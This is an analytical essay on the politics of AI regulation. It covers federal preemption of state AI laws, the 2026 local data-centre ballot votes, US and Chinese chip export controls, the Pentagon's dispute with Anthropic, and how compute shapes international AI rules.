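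A floor could still help a developer indirectly. If the federal rule satisfied most legislatures, fewer of them would write their own.

### The argument for one national standard

The industry has a public-interest argument as well as a self-interested one. A model trained in one place is sold in every state, so the strictest legislature can end up setting the rule for people who did not elect it. Voters in Ohio, for example, have no say over a California law that delays a model they would like to use.

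Conflicting rules also multiply fixed costs, which take up a larger share of small developers' revenue. If 20 states each required a separate $2 million audit, the $40 million total would be 0.08% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 6.7% for one with $600 million. A single rulebook could therefore increase competition.

The federal government also has intelligence agencies and testing staff that states lack. The June draft would have given the federal AI testing centre $100 million a year, up from $15 million. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone.

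CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption that state laws slow adoption. If the true effect on adoption were a tenth as large, the total would fall to roughly $95 billion.

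CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures overstate the patchwork facing frontier developers, because they cover every use of AI. Trahan's summary names only three state laws that closely resemble the FRONTIER Act, and New York has already aligned its law with California's. The industry's argument is more persuasive about the future, when 20 states might have such laws, than about the present.

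Defenders of state law reply that Congress may never act. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. He objected that the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. If a new danger appeared in the second year of a three-year freeze, states would have to wait for Congress to act or for the freeze to end.

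Both sides could accept a strong federal law that overrides state rules on the same narrow subjects, which is roughly what the July bill offered. The remaining disagreement is whether the federal duties are strict enough to justify giving up those state rules. A weak federal standard with full preemption would be much harder to defend on public-interest grounds.

### Forty of forty-one

Many voters have an opinion about a data centre near their home, though few have read a preemption clause. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois seven. The others were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm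 elections* counts 45 measures, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states. The counts probably differ because people disagree about what qualifies as a data-centre measure.

The questions differed a lot:

| Type of measure | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Binding inside the municipality |
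| Ban above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Binding, but allows small data centres |
| Voter approval for large projects | Janesville, Wisconsin | Binding, but voters can approve a project later |
| Permission to build in a named area | Boulder City, Nevada | Voters refused, so existing limits stay |
| Advisory question | Several places in Illinois, one in New Jersey | Not binding |

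The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes the Wisconsin measure as covering any development that costs more than $450 million. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives narrower wording that applies to a single industrial site.

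A limit of 25 megawatts rules out frontier training. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 25 megawatts can power roughly 18,000 chips, while the hypothetical training run at California's threshold used 100,000. In Piqua, Meta plans a data centre of up to 1,400 megawatts, 56 times the limit.

Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. More than half of the measures nationwide began with citizens' petitions (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). People collect signatures where opposition is already strong, so the figure of 40 of 41 is less representative than it sounds.

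The direct effect on the supply of compute is probably small. Forty municipalities are about 0.2% of the roughly 19,500 in the United States, and Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* describes the places that voted as small and rural. A company can often build in the next town. State legislatures may also be able to override local bans, much as Congress could override state AI laws. Courts can also keep a question off the ballot. In March 2026 a Missouri judge ruled that voters in Independence couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre.

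The effect on politicians could be much larger. Piqua's voters removed their mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's project. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September, weeks before the election, to stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to a Democrat who wants a moratorium until the state passes new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

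Abbott's order is better evidence for Culpepper's argument than his defeat. Voters had many reasons to choose a Democrat that year, but the order was a specific policy change against the owners, made while the subject was in the news. Other Republicans moved the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that the party's politicians had largely supported data centres and began to raise concerns only as their own voters grew angry.

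The result also fits Smith's finding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disagree about safety laws, but they are united in needing data centres, and they lost almost everywhere on that issue. A ballot measure is an easy test for both theories to pass, though, because lobbyists can't negotiate the details with an electorate and the campaign itself makes the question prominent.

### What voters were angry about

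In polls, most Americans say they don't want a data centre nearby. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their community. A Gallup survey earlier in the year found about 71% opposed and barely a quarter in favour, according to The McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

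It is harder to tell how much AI affected people's votes. In the exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, while fewer than 0.5% in the earlier New York Times/Siena poll named AI as their most important issue. These results are compatible, because someone who cares most about prices, then corruption, then data centres could be in the first group but not the second. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't distinguish voters who fear dangerous models from those who fear higher electricity bills.

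Most of the other evidence suggests that people are worried about the financial cost. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In Texas, campaigners attacked a sales tax exemption that the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost close to $3.3 billion. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres partly as a stand-in for wider worries about the economy.

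This limits what we can infer from the votes about AI safety laws. A candidate who promises to stop data centres from raising electricity bills has promised nothing about audits or incident reports, and she could vote for full preemption of state safety laws without breaking her word. Owners could therefore lose the public argument about land and electricity while facing little public pressure over model safety.

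Public anger over data centres might spread to other AI issues. A voter who distrusts Meta because of a data centre may also distrust its views on preemption, and a politician who has opposed the industry once risks less by doing so again. Researchers could test this by checking whether legislators from districts with data-centre disputes become more likely to support safety laws than similar legislators from districts without them.

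### Where the theory fits badly

The executive order is the hardest case to explain because it was highly public, came five months after the 99-to-1 vote, and still gave most owners what they had asked for. Public attention may matter less when one person decides. A second-term president can't run again, so he doesn't risk losing an election for helping the industry, as a senator does. The order also reverses Schattschneider's account, because the losing side moved the fight to a smaller arena.

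But the order has limited legal force. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is void where it conflicts with federal regulation. Butler's group says the commission has no authority to eliminate state laws either.

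A threat can work before a court rules on it. A state that expects $300 million in broadband money may soften its AI law if it doubts the law is worth that much, even if it would probably win the case. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and the new version drops many of the testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so Colorado might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

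Governors and attorneys general would have a reason to oppose preemption even if no voter had heard of it, because it takes away their own powers. Their letters may have influenced the Senate more than public opinion did, especially since 17 of the governors belonged to the party that controlled it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look at other bills that limit state powers on subjects that voters ignore. If governors usually stop those bills as well, public attention explains less of the outcome.

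Companies also lose some fights that get little public attention. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in a Connecticut committee in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, but he signed it. One defeat doesn't refute Culpepper, who claims only that business has an advantage when few people are watching, but it does count against the idea that the industry always wins on technical bills.

The revised FRONTIER Act will be a better test, because somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. Suppose the federal law requires yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state requires reports within 24 hours and no audits. The state keeps its 24-hour deadline if a court compares the laws clause by clause, but it could lose its whole law if the court compares them overall. Few voters will follow the wording that settles this, so Culpepper's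 theory predicts that the owners will have more influence over it than they had over the moratorium.

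## Governments against owners over chip exports and national security

Since October 2022 the US government has kept Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, even though Nvidia became the world's most valuable company during that period. Culpepper's theory would predict rules that suit Nvidia, because few voters follow the licensing of chip exports. One explanation for the restrictions is state autonomy, which is officials' capacity to pursue their own aims against the wishes of powerful firms.

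### Officials with aims of their own

Stephen Krasner's *Defending the National Interest* (1978) examined American investment in foreign oil, rubber, copper and other raw materials. Krasner looked for cases where officials and companies wanted different things, because cases where they agreed can't show who was in charge. After the 1953 coup in Iran, for example, the big American oil companies already had plenty of oil and were reluctant to take on Iran's. The US government wanted a stable, anti-communist Iran and persuaded them to join a consortium there, partly by protecting them from antitrust law.

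Krasner counted an aim as the state's own only if officials kept to it for years and it didn't consistently benefit one group. He found that the White House and the State Department did better when they could act without Congress. Export controls should therefore be a good place to find state autonomy, since the executive branch can tighten or relax them without a vote.

A government may want to act but lack the capacity to do so, as Theda Skocpol stressed in her introduction to *Bringing the State Back In* (1985). During the New Deal of the 1930s, the Agriculture Department had experienced staff and could run a large farm programme, but the new agency for industry had few experts and relied on the businesses it was supposed to direct. A government could likewise write a strict rule on chip exports but lack the inspectors to catch smugglers.

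Eric Nordlinger went further in *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981), arguing that officials are autonomous whenever they follow their own preferences, even if everyone else agrees with them. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. An official's decision to allow chip sales doesn't show whether she made it because she believes in the sales or because Nvidia asked for them.

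Open disagreement between officials and a rich owner is the best evidence on whether officials act autonomously. The theory that they do gains support if they held an aim before the dispute, kept it for years at the owner's expense, and weren't simply helping a rival owner or following the voters. Giving up the aim when the owner objected counts against the theory only if nothing else had changed, because autonomous officials can also change their minds.

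### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia had warned investors a few weeks earlier that new licence requirements put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. The company soon had a substitute, the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly.

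In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, dropped the data-exchange test. It now judges chips mainly by their total processing performance:

TPP = speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. BIS set the main limit at 4,800, just low enough to cover the A800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below that limit.

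| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 16,000 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200, of the Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Not allowed |

Before the 2023 change, China and other restricted countries accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. China's share then fell to around 5%, but strong demand elsewhere still raised data-centre revenue from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion in a single quarter. The tightening also helped Nvidia by restricting Chinese chip developers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS required factories to get a licence before sending chips to two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

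The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, issued a week before President Biden left office, would have extended licensing to the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg say it was meant to give buyers and countries that accepted security conditions access to the largest groups of chips. Close allies could have bought freely, while most countries would have faced a cap of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret".

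In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 3% in late trading on the first news of this, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. But the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and lawyers couldn't be sure which of the older requirements it repeated still applied.

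### The reversals of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). Without the licence requirement, the H20 would have brought in about $7.1 billion that quarter, or 15% of the company's revenue.

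Three months later, the administration promised to allow H20 sales again (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

Nvidia gained very little from this at first. Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* that the company sold no H20 chips to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July. It sold only about $50 million worth in the next quarter. Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia also warned investors it might never get American approval for a product that could compete in China, and would then "effectively be foreclosed" from the country's data centres.

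The administration made a similar concession that November, when BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions from listed foreign companies to their affiliates.

Then in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government collects this share through a 25% tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The chips take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

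A BIS rule put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The agency's default had been to refuse licences for such chips, but it would now consider each application separately, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

### Capture, a new president or a theory about China

The change of president explains the end of the AI Diffusion Rule fairly well. The Trump administration had targeted the rule, though Axios reports that chip companies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were also lobbying against it. But the same administration restricted the H20 and then allowed it again three months later, so the change of president can't explain that reversal.

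Officials may sincerely have believed that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted". According to Fierce Sensors, Huang had made the same case to investors, telling them that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally" and that a $50 billion market was now closed.

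There is a reasonable argument for letting Nvidia sell chips in China. Programmers who have written software for Nvidia's chips need time and money to move it to Huawei's. Each chip Nvidia sells there may also take a sale from Huawei, which leaves Huawei less money to improve its next design.

The argument is weak on timing, because a chip adds to China's computing power as soon as someone plugs it in, while the benefits of dependence come later and only if Chinese companies keep buying. Washington approved H200 sales to ten companies, and James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each may buy up to 100,000 chips. That maximum of a million H200s would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

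The payments also fit the theory badly. If the aim was to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, officials should have wanted the chips to be cheap. A 25% tariff makes Huawei's products more attractive unless Nvidia absorbs the cost.

A trade bargain fits both the payments and the timing better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that the United States had used the H20 controls in its negotiations with Beijing, and the H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. If a trade bargain was the main reason, the Chinese government had more influence than Nvidia, because it could offer to ease its own export controls on rare earths.

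Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense is harder to establish. Huang lobbied for months to change the policy, and it then moved in Nvidia's direction, which meets part of their standard. But the standard also requires that the public lost, and anyone who accepts the dependence theory will deny that it did. Nvidia also didn't get permission to sell Blackwell chips, which Trump had considered allowing but key members of his cabinet opposed. The reversals are good evidence that Nvidia had access and probably some influence, but they don't prove capture.

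### Owners on opposite sides

Chip sellers, laboratories and cloud companies have different interests in these controls. Anthropic warned in 2025 against export rules that were too lenient. Amodei, its chief executive, later compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia wanted the controls loosened, and Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers, supported a bill that would have put American buyers first.

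That bill was the GAIN AI Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, a company that wanted to export advanced chips to China would have had to confirm that:

- American customers didn't want them;
- there was no backlog of American orders;
- the export wouldn't delay deliveries at home;
- it wouldn't harm American companies operating abroad.

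In a shortage, this could amount to an export ban. If American companies had ordered 100,000 more chips than Nvidia could make, Nvidia couldn't truthfully confirm that there was no backlog, even if it wanted to export only a few. Nvidia replied that no American customer was short of chips.

Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill in December 2025. Huang met Trump and members of Congress on 3 December, and by that day negotiators had left the provision out, according to *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* in Transport Topics. The article's headline presents this as a result of Nvidia's lobbying, but the White House had also lobbied against the provision, and Sacks, its AI adviser, had repeatedly proposed selling more chips to China. The bill might therefore have failed even without Nvidia's lobbying.

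Whatever the cause, two of the largest owners of compute lost to their supplier. This outcome is a problem for any theory in which "the industry" gets what it wants, and the models of rival lobbying explain it better. If lobbying by Nvidia and its customers cancelled out, White House officials could follow their own preference more freely than they could have against a united industry.

Microsoft and Amazon got part of what they wanted a month later. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions for a licence, one of which limits the total processing performance exported to 50% of that shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers received 200,000 H200s, Nvidia could send at most 100,000 to China. The rule also required evidence that the buyer would stop military users from accessing the chips remotely.

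### The controls tighten again in 2026

The January rule was the last big concession. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that companies with headquarters or a parent company in China need a licence for advanced chips even if they are located elsewhere, such as a subsidiary in Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, traces this requirement to November 2023, and a BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified it. But if the confusion after May 2025 let such subsidiaries buy chips, Nvidia may have gained more from that confusion than from the permission to sell H20s.

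In June the government also applied export controls to models. Its directive barred foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, an owner that had asked for strict controls on chips.

Sales of the H200 in China began slowly. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer, and Nvidia said that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the next quarter, around 2% of the total revenue it had forecast, and then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

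Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese companies. US officials suspected it of diverting chips to China.

Bessent complained in public that his department, the State and Defence Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, hadn't acted. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) carried his remarks on 13 November. Three days later the government released a new rule, which took effect on 19 November.

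Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's main parts. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, less than 1% of the chips in a training run at California's threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exclusion.

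The same rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia formally won its campaign against Biden's worldwide system, but on the same day it lost the freedom to sell in Southeast Asia. American cloud companies did better, because the exclusion lets them keep building in the five countries while their local competitors wait for licences.

### Who wrote the November rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other agencies for comment. But according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

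If he is right, it is too simple to ask whether "the state" is autonomous. Some officials pursued an aim that cost Nvidia money, while the department with the power to act held them back. Lutnick's department might have delayed because of Nvidia's lobbying, but Trump gave another reason, that Lutnick wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice Departments defended their record in a joint statement, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). They said Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025.

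The scandal also makes the rule an imperfect test of state autonomy. Officials wanted to act before the public was watching, as the theory predicts, but they succeeded only once it was. Congress was pressing them too. The House had passed a bill to control remote access. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, both accused Nvidia of risking national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

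The administration was helping Nvidia's chief executive in the same month that it was regulating the company. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to let officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

Nvidia adapted quickly, promising to make companies that rent out its chips check who and where their users are, and supporting limits set by Congress (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Nvidia may sincerely support these measures, or it may be trying to avoid something worse. An analyst who treated Nvidia's new position as its ideal rule would make the mistake Dür warns about and overstate how close the November rule came to what the company wanted.

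The long-term trend is stronger evidence for state autonomy than any single rule. Morrison Foerster describes BIS as expanding the controls since October 2022 "in fits and starts". Presidents of both parties have kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, though one of them relaxed the limits on older ones. By Krasner's standard of persistence, that looks like the state's own aim. But the policy also suits Anthropic and other American laboratories, and four years is short compared with the decades Krasner studied.

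### How much Nvidia moved two decisions

The H200 decision can be measured with TPP. Suppose Nvidia's ideal was to sell the B200, with a TPP of 36,000. The most powerful chip it could sell before the decision was the H20, at 2,400, and afterwards it was the H200, at 16,000. If nothing would have changed without Nvidia, its influence in thousands of TPP was:

|2.4 − 36| − |16 − 36| = 33.6 − 20 = 13.6

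On that assumption, Nvidia closed about 40% of the gap between the old limit and its ideal. But if Trump would have offered the H200 to Xi anyway, R0 is also 16 and Nvidia's influence was zero. Its influence was probably somewhere in between, because AsiaOne reports both the summit and months of lobbying by Huang, and both could have contributed. The measure also leaves out the 25% tariff and the limits on quantity.

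Invented numbers on the scale from 0 to 10 show why Nvidia's influence depends on the date at which it is measured. Suppose Nvidia's ideal was a 2 and the controls stood at 4 for most of 2026, but the Treasury would have raised them to 6 in the spring without Nvidia's lobbying. During the delay, the company's influence was |6 − 2| − |4 − 2| = 2. After the scandal, the November rule raised the controls to 7, and Nvidia's influence fell to |6 − 2| − |7 − 2| = −1. A company can therefore profit from months of delay and still end up with a stricter rule than if it had stayed out of politics.

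Nvidia may have lost more in market value than it lost directly from the export rules. By early December, its shares had lost more than $2 trillion in value since their October peak, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), though investors also had concerns besides exports to China.

### Beijing and its own companies

Chinese officials are freer than American ones to overrule companies, and they have no opposition party to punish them for it. But they considerably softened their first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet, published the draft on 11 April and took comments for a month. It issued the final rules in July with six other government bodies.

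| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public |
| Training data | Developer must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Developer must take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so it doesn't recur | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
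| Users' identity | Developer must collect real names | No such clause |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | Existing laws apply |

No developer could have guaranteed that billions of web pages were true, so the draft might have stopped Chinese companies from releasing large models. Companies and academics criticised it, and the final text looks like a response to them. But the additional signatories to the final text included the economic planning agency and the science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote technology. They could have demanded the same changes without hearing from a company. Chinese drafting is too secretive for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

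Both versions require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens the government. Officials made concessions on developers' costs but kept the political controls, as a state with its own priorities would.

The conflict is clearer in Beijing's treatment of American chips. In July 2025 officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In 2026 they let in H200s only in small batches. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Their combined computing power was more than half the total owned by all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

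ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba needed more computing power and had American permission to buy it, but their own government was holding back the purchases. Huawei and other Chinese chip makers gained from this decision, so their lobbying might be part of the explanation. But China's leaders have pursued self-sufficiency in chips for more than a decade, since before the present AI boom. This is probably the best evidence of state autonomy in the dispute, because the state kept to an old aim despite large and visible harm to its richest technology companies.

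It also weakens the American theory of dependence, because a government that can stop its companies from buying foreign chips can keep them from depending on those chips.

China still has no general AI law. Its cabinet put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but officials relied on narrower rules. In November 2026 the economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Comparing the first public draft with the final law, as in the comparison above, would help test whether Chinese developers can still win concessions.

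### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The US government has also punished an owner directly. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defence Department in July 2025, but the two later fell out over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude wouldn't be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

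In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. This went further than changing suppliers over disliked terms, because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The contract Anthropic lost was worth only about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so the effect on contractors could easily cost the company more.

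The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. She concluded that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the department had retaliated against the company for its criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

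On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

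The rulings differ partly because they rest on different laws. A government can have a reasonable security concern about a supplier and also want to punish it for speaking out. A court that considers only the security concern may never examine whether the government also wanted to punish the supplier.

This case is evidence of state autonomy, because officials imposed their will on a rich owner. But autonomy is not necessarily a virtue, since officials who ignore an industry can also harm the public, for instance by punishing a company for refusing to help with surveillance. Defenders of the department would answer that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools.

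The government's independence also had limits. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defence Department, was using Mythos even after the dispute began. If only one or two companies can supply a capability that the military wants, officials can punish one of them only to the extent that they can do without its product. The dispute may also lead a laboratory that depends more than Anthropic does on government contracts to accept terms it would once have refused, and nobody outside the negotiations would know.

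## How states that hold compute shape international rules

A government that can overrule its own technology companies may still have to bargain with other governments, because models and chips cross borders. The United States and China have authority over the companies that own most of the world's frontier compute. This authority might let them decide what international AI rules contain, or whether such rules exist.

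### Three explanations of who writes the rules

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which agreement to make. Scholars had often blamed failed cooperation instead on states' fear that others would cheat. Several agreements would have left every state better off than no agreement, and power decided which one they got.

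Suppose two states can choose between these outcomes:

| | State with compute | State without compute |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | 1 |
| Voluntary incident reports | 8 | 3 |
| Compulsory inspections | 5 | 6 |

Both states prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. If the state with compute builds so many data centres that it would get 6 without any agreement, inspections would leave it worse off than no deal. The other state then has to accept voluntary reports or get nothing.

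In satellite photography, one of Krasner's cases, countries with satellites could photograph any other country, so they had little reason to accept other countries' demands for a right of consent. Radio frequencies were different because almost any country could spoil a frequency for its neighbours by broadcasting on it. Poorer countries could use this power to bargain for guaranteed access.

Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), traces regulatory power to the size of a state's internal market and names the United States and the EU as the great powers of regulation. If they agree, other countries will usually follow, because companies in those countries need access to the US and EU markets. If they disagree, the result may be rival standards, or "sham standards" that governments sign and don't enforce. The paper *Even Giants* (2022) objects that a big market isn't enough, because a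 government also needs what the paper calls regulatory capacity, the ability to write, monitor and enforce rules at home.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can set rules for foreign companies without anyone's agreement. Companies that want European customers must obey European law, and they may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. That depends on how cheaply they can make a separate version for Europe. If the EU required developers to change how they train their models, training a second model for the rest of the world might cost another $180 million, the earlier estimate for a run of 10^26 operations, so most developers would sell the changed model everywhere. If the EU required a warning label, they could easily add it only in Europe.

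| Theory | Who decides | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Krasner | States that can best do without an agreement | The text favours states that needed it more |
| Drezner | States with the largest markets, if they agree | Rules work without them, or fail despite their agreement |
| Bradford | One large market with strict rules | Companies follow the rules only in that market |

None of these theories is about compute. The idea that compute gives a state power to make rules is closest to Krasner's theory, since a state with plenty of compute loses less when talks fail.

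### Which countries have AI compute

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. For example, if Amazon owns a data centre in Germany that uses Nvidia chips, the compute is German by location but American by ownership and supply.

The researchers studied nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. They counted each provider's cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, and recorded which had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had them. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI. According to The New York Times' 2025 account of the research, American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI chips,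 Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

This method counts a region with 1,000 chips the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out private data centres, such as those Meta uses for its own models. Epoch AI's newer estimates of chip ownership avoid both problems. They put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, although these companies ran about 30% of the regions with AI chips. The United States is therefore far ahead of China, and if compute gives states influence over international rules, Washington should get its way more often than Beijing.

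### A treaty that lets states choose

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members took part in the negotiations, but China didn't.

According to press reports at the time, American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI unless a country chose to go further. Britain, Canada and Japan reportedly supported them, while the European Commission wanted private companies included.

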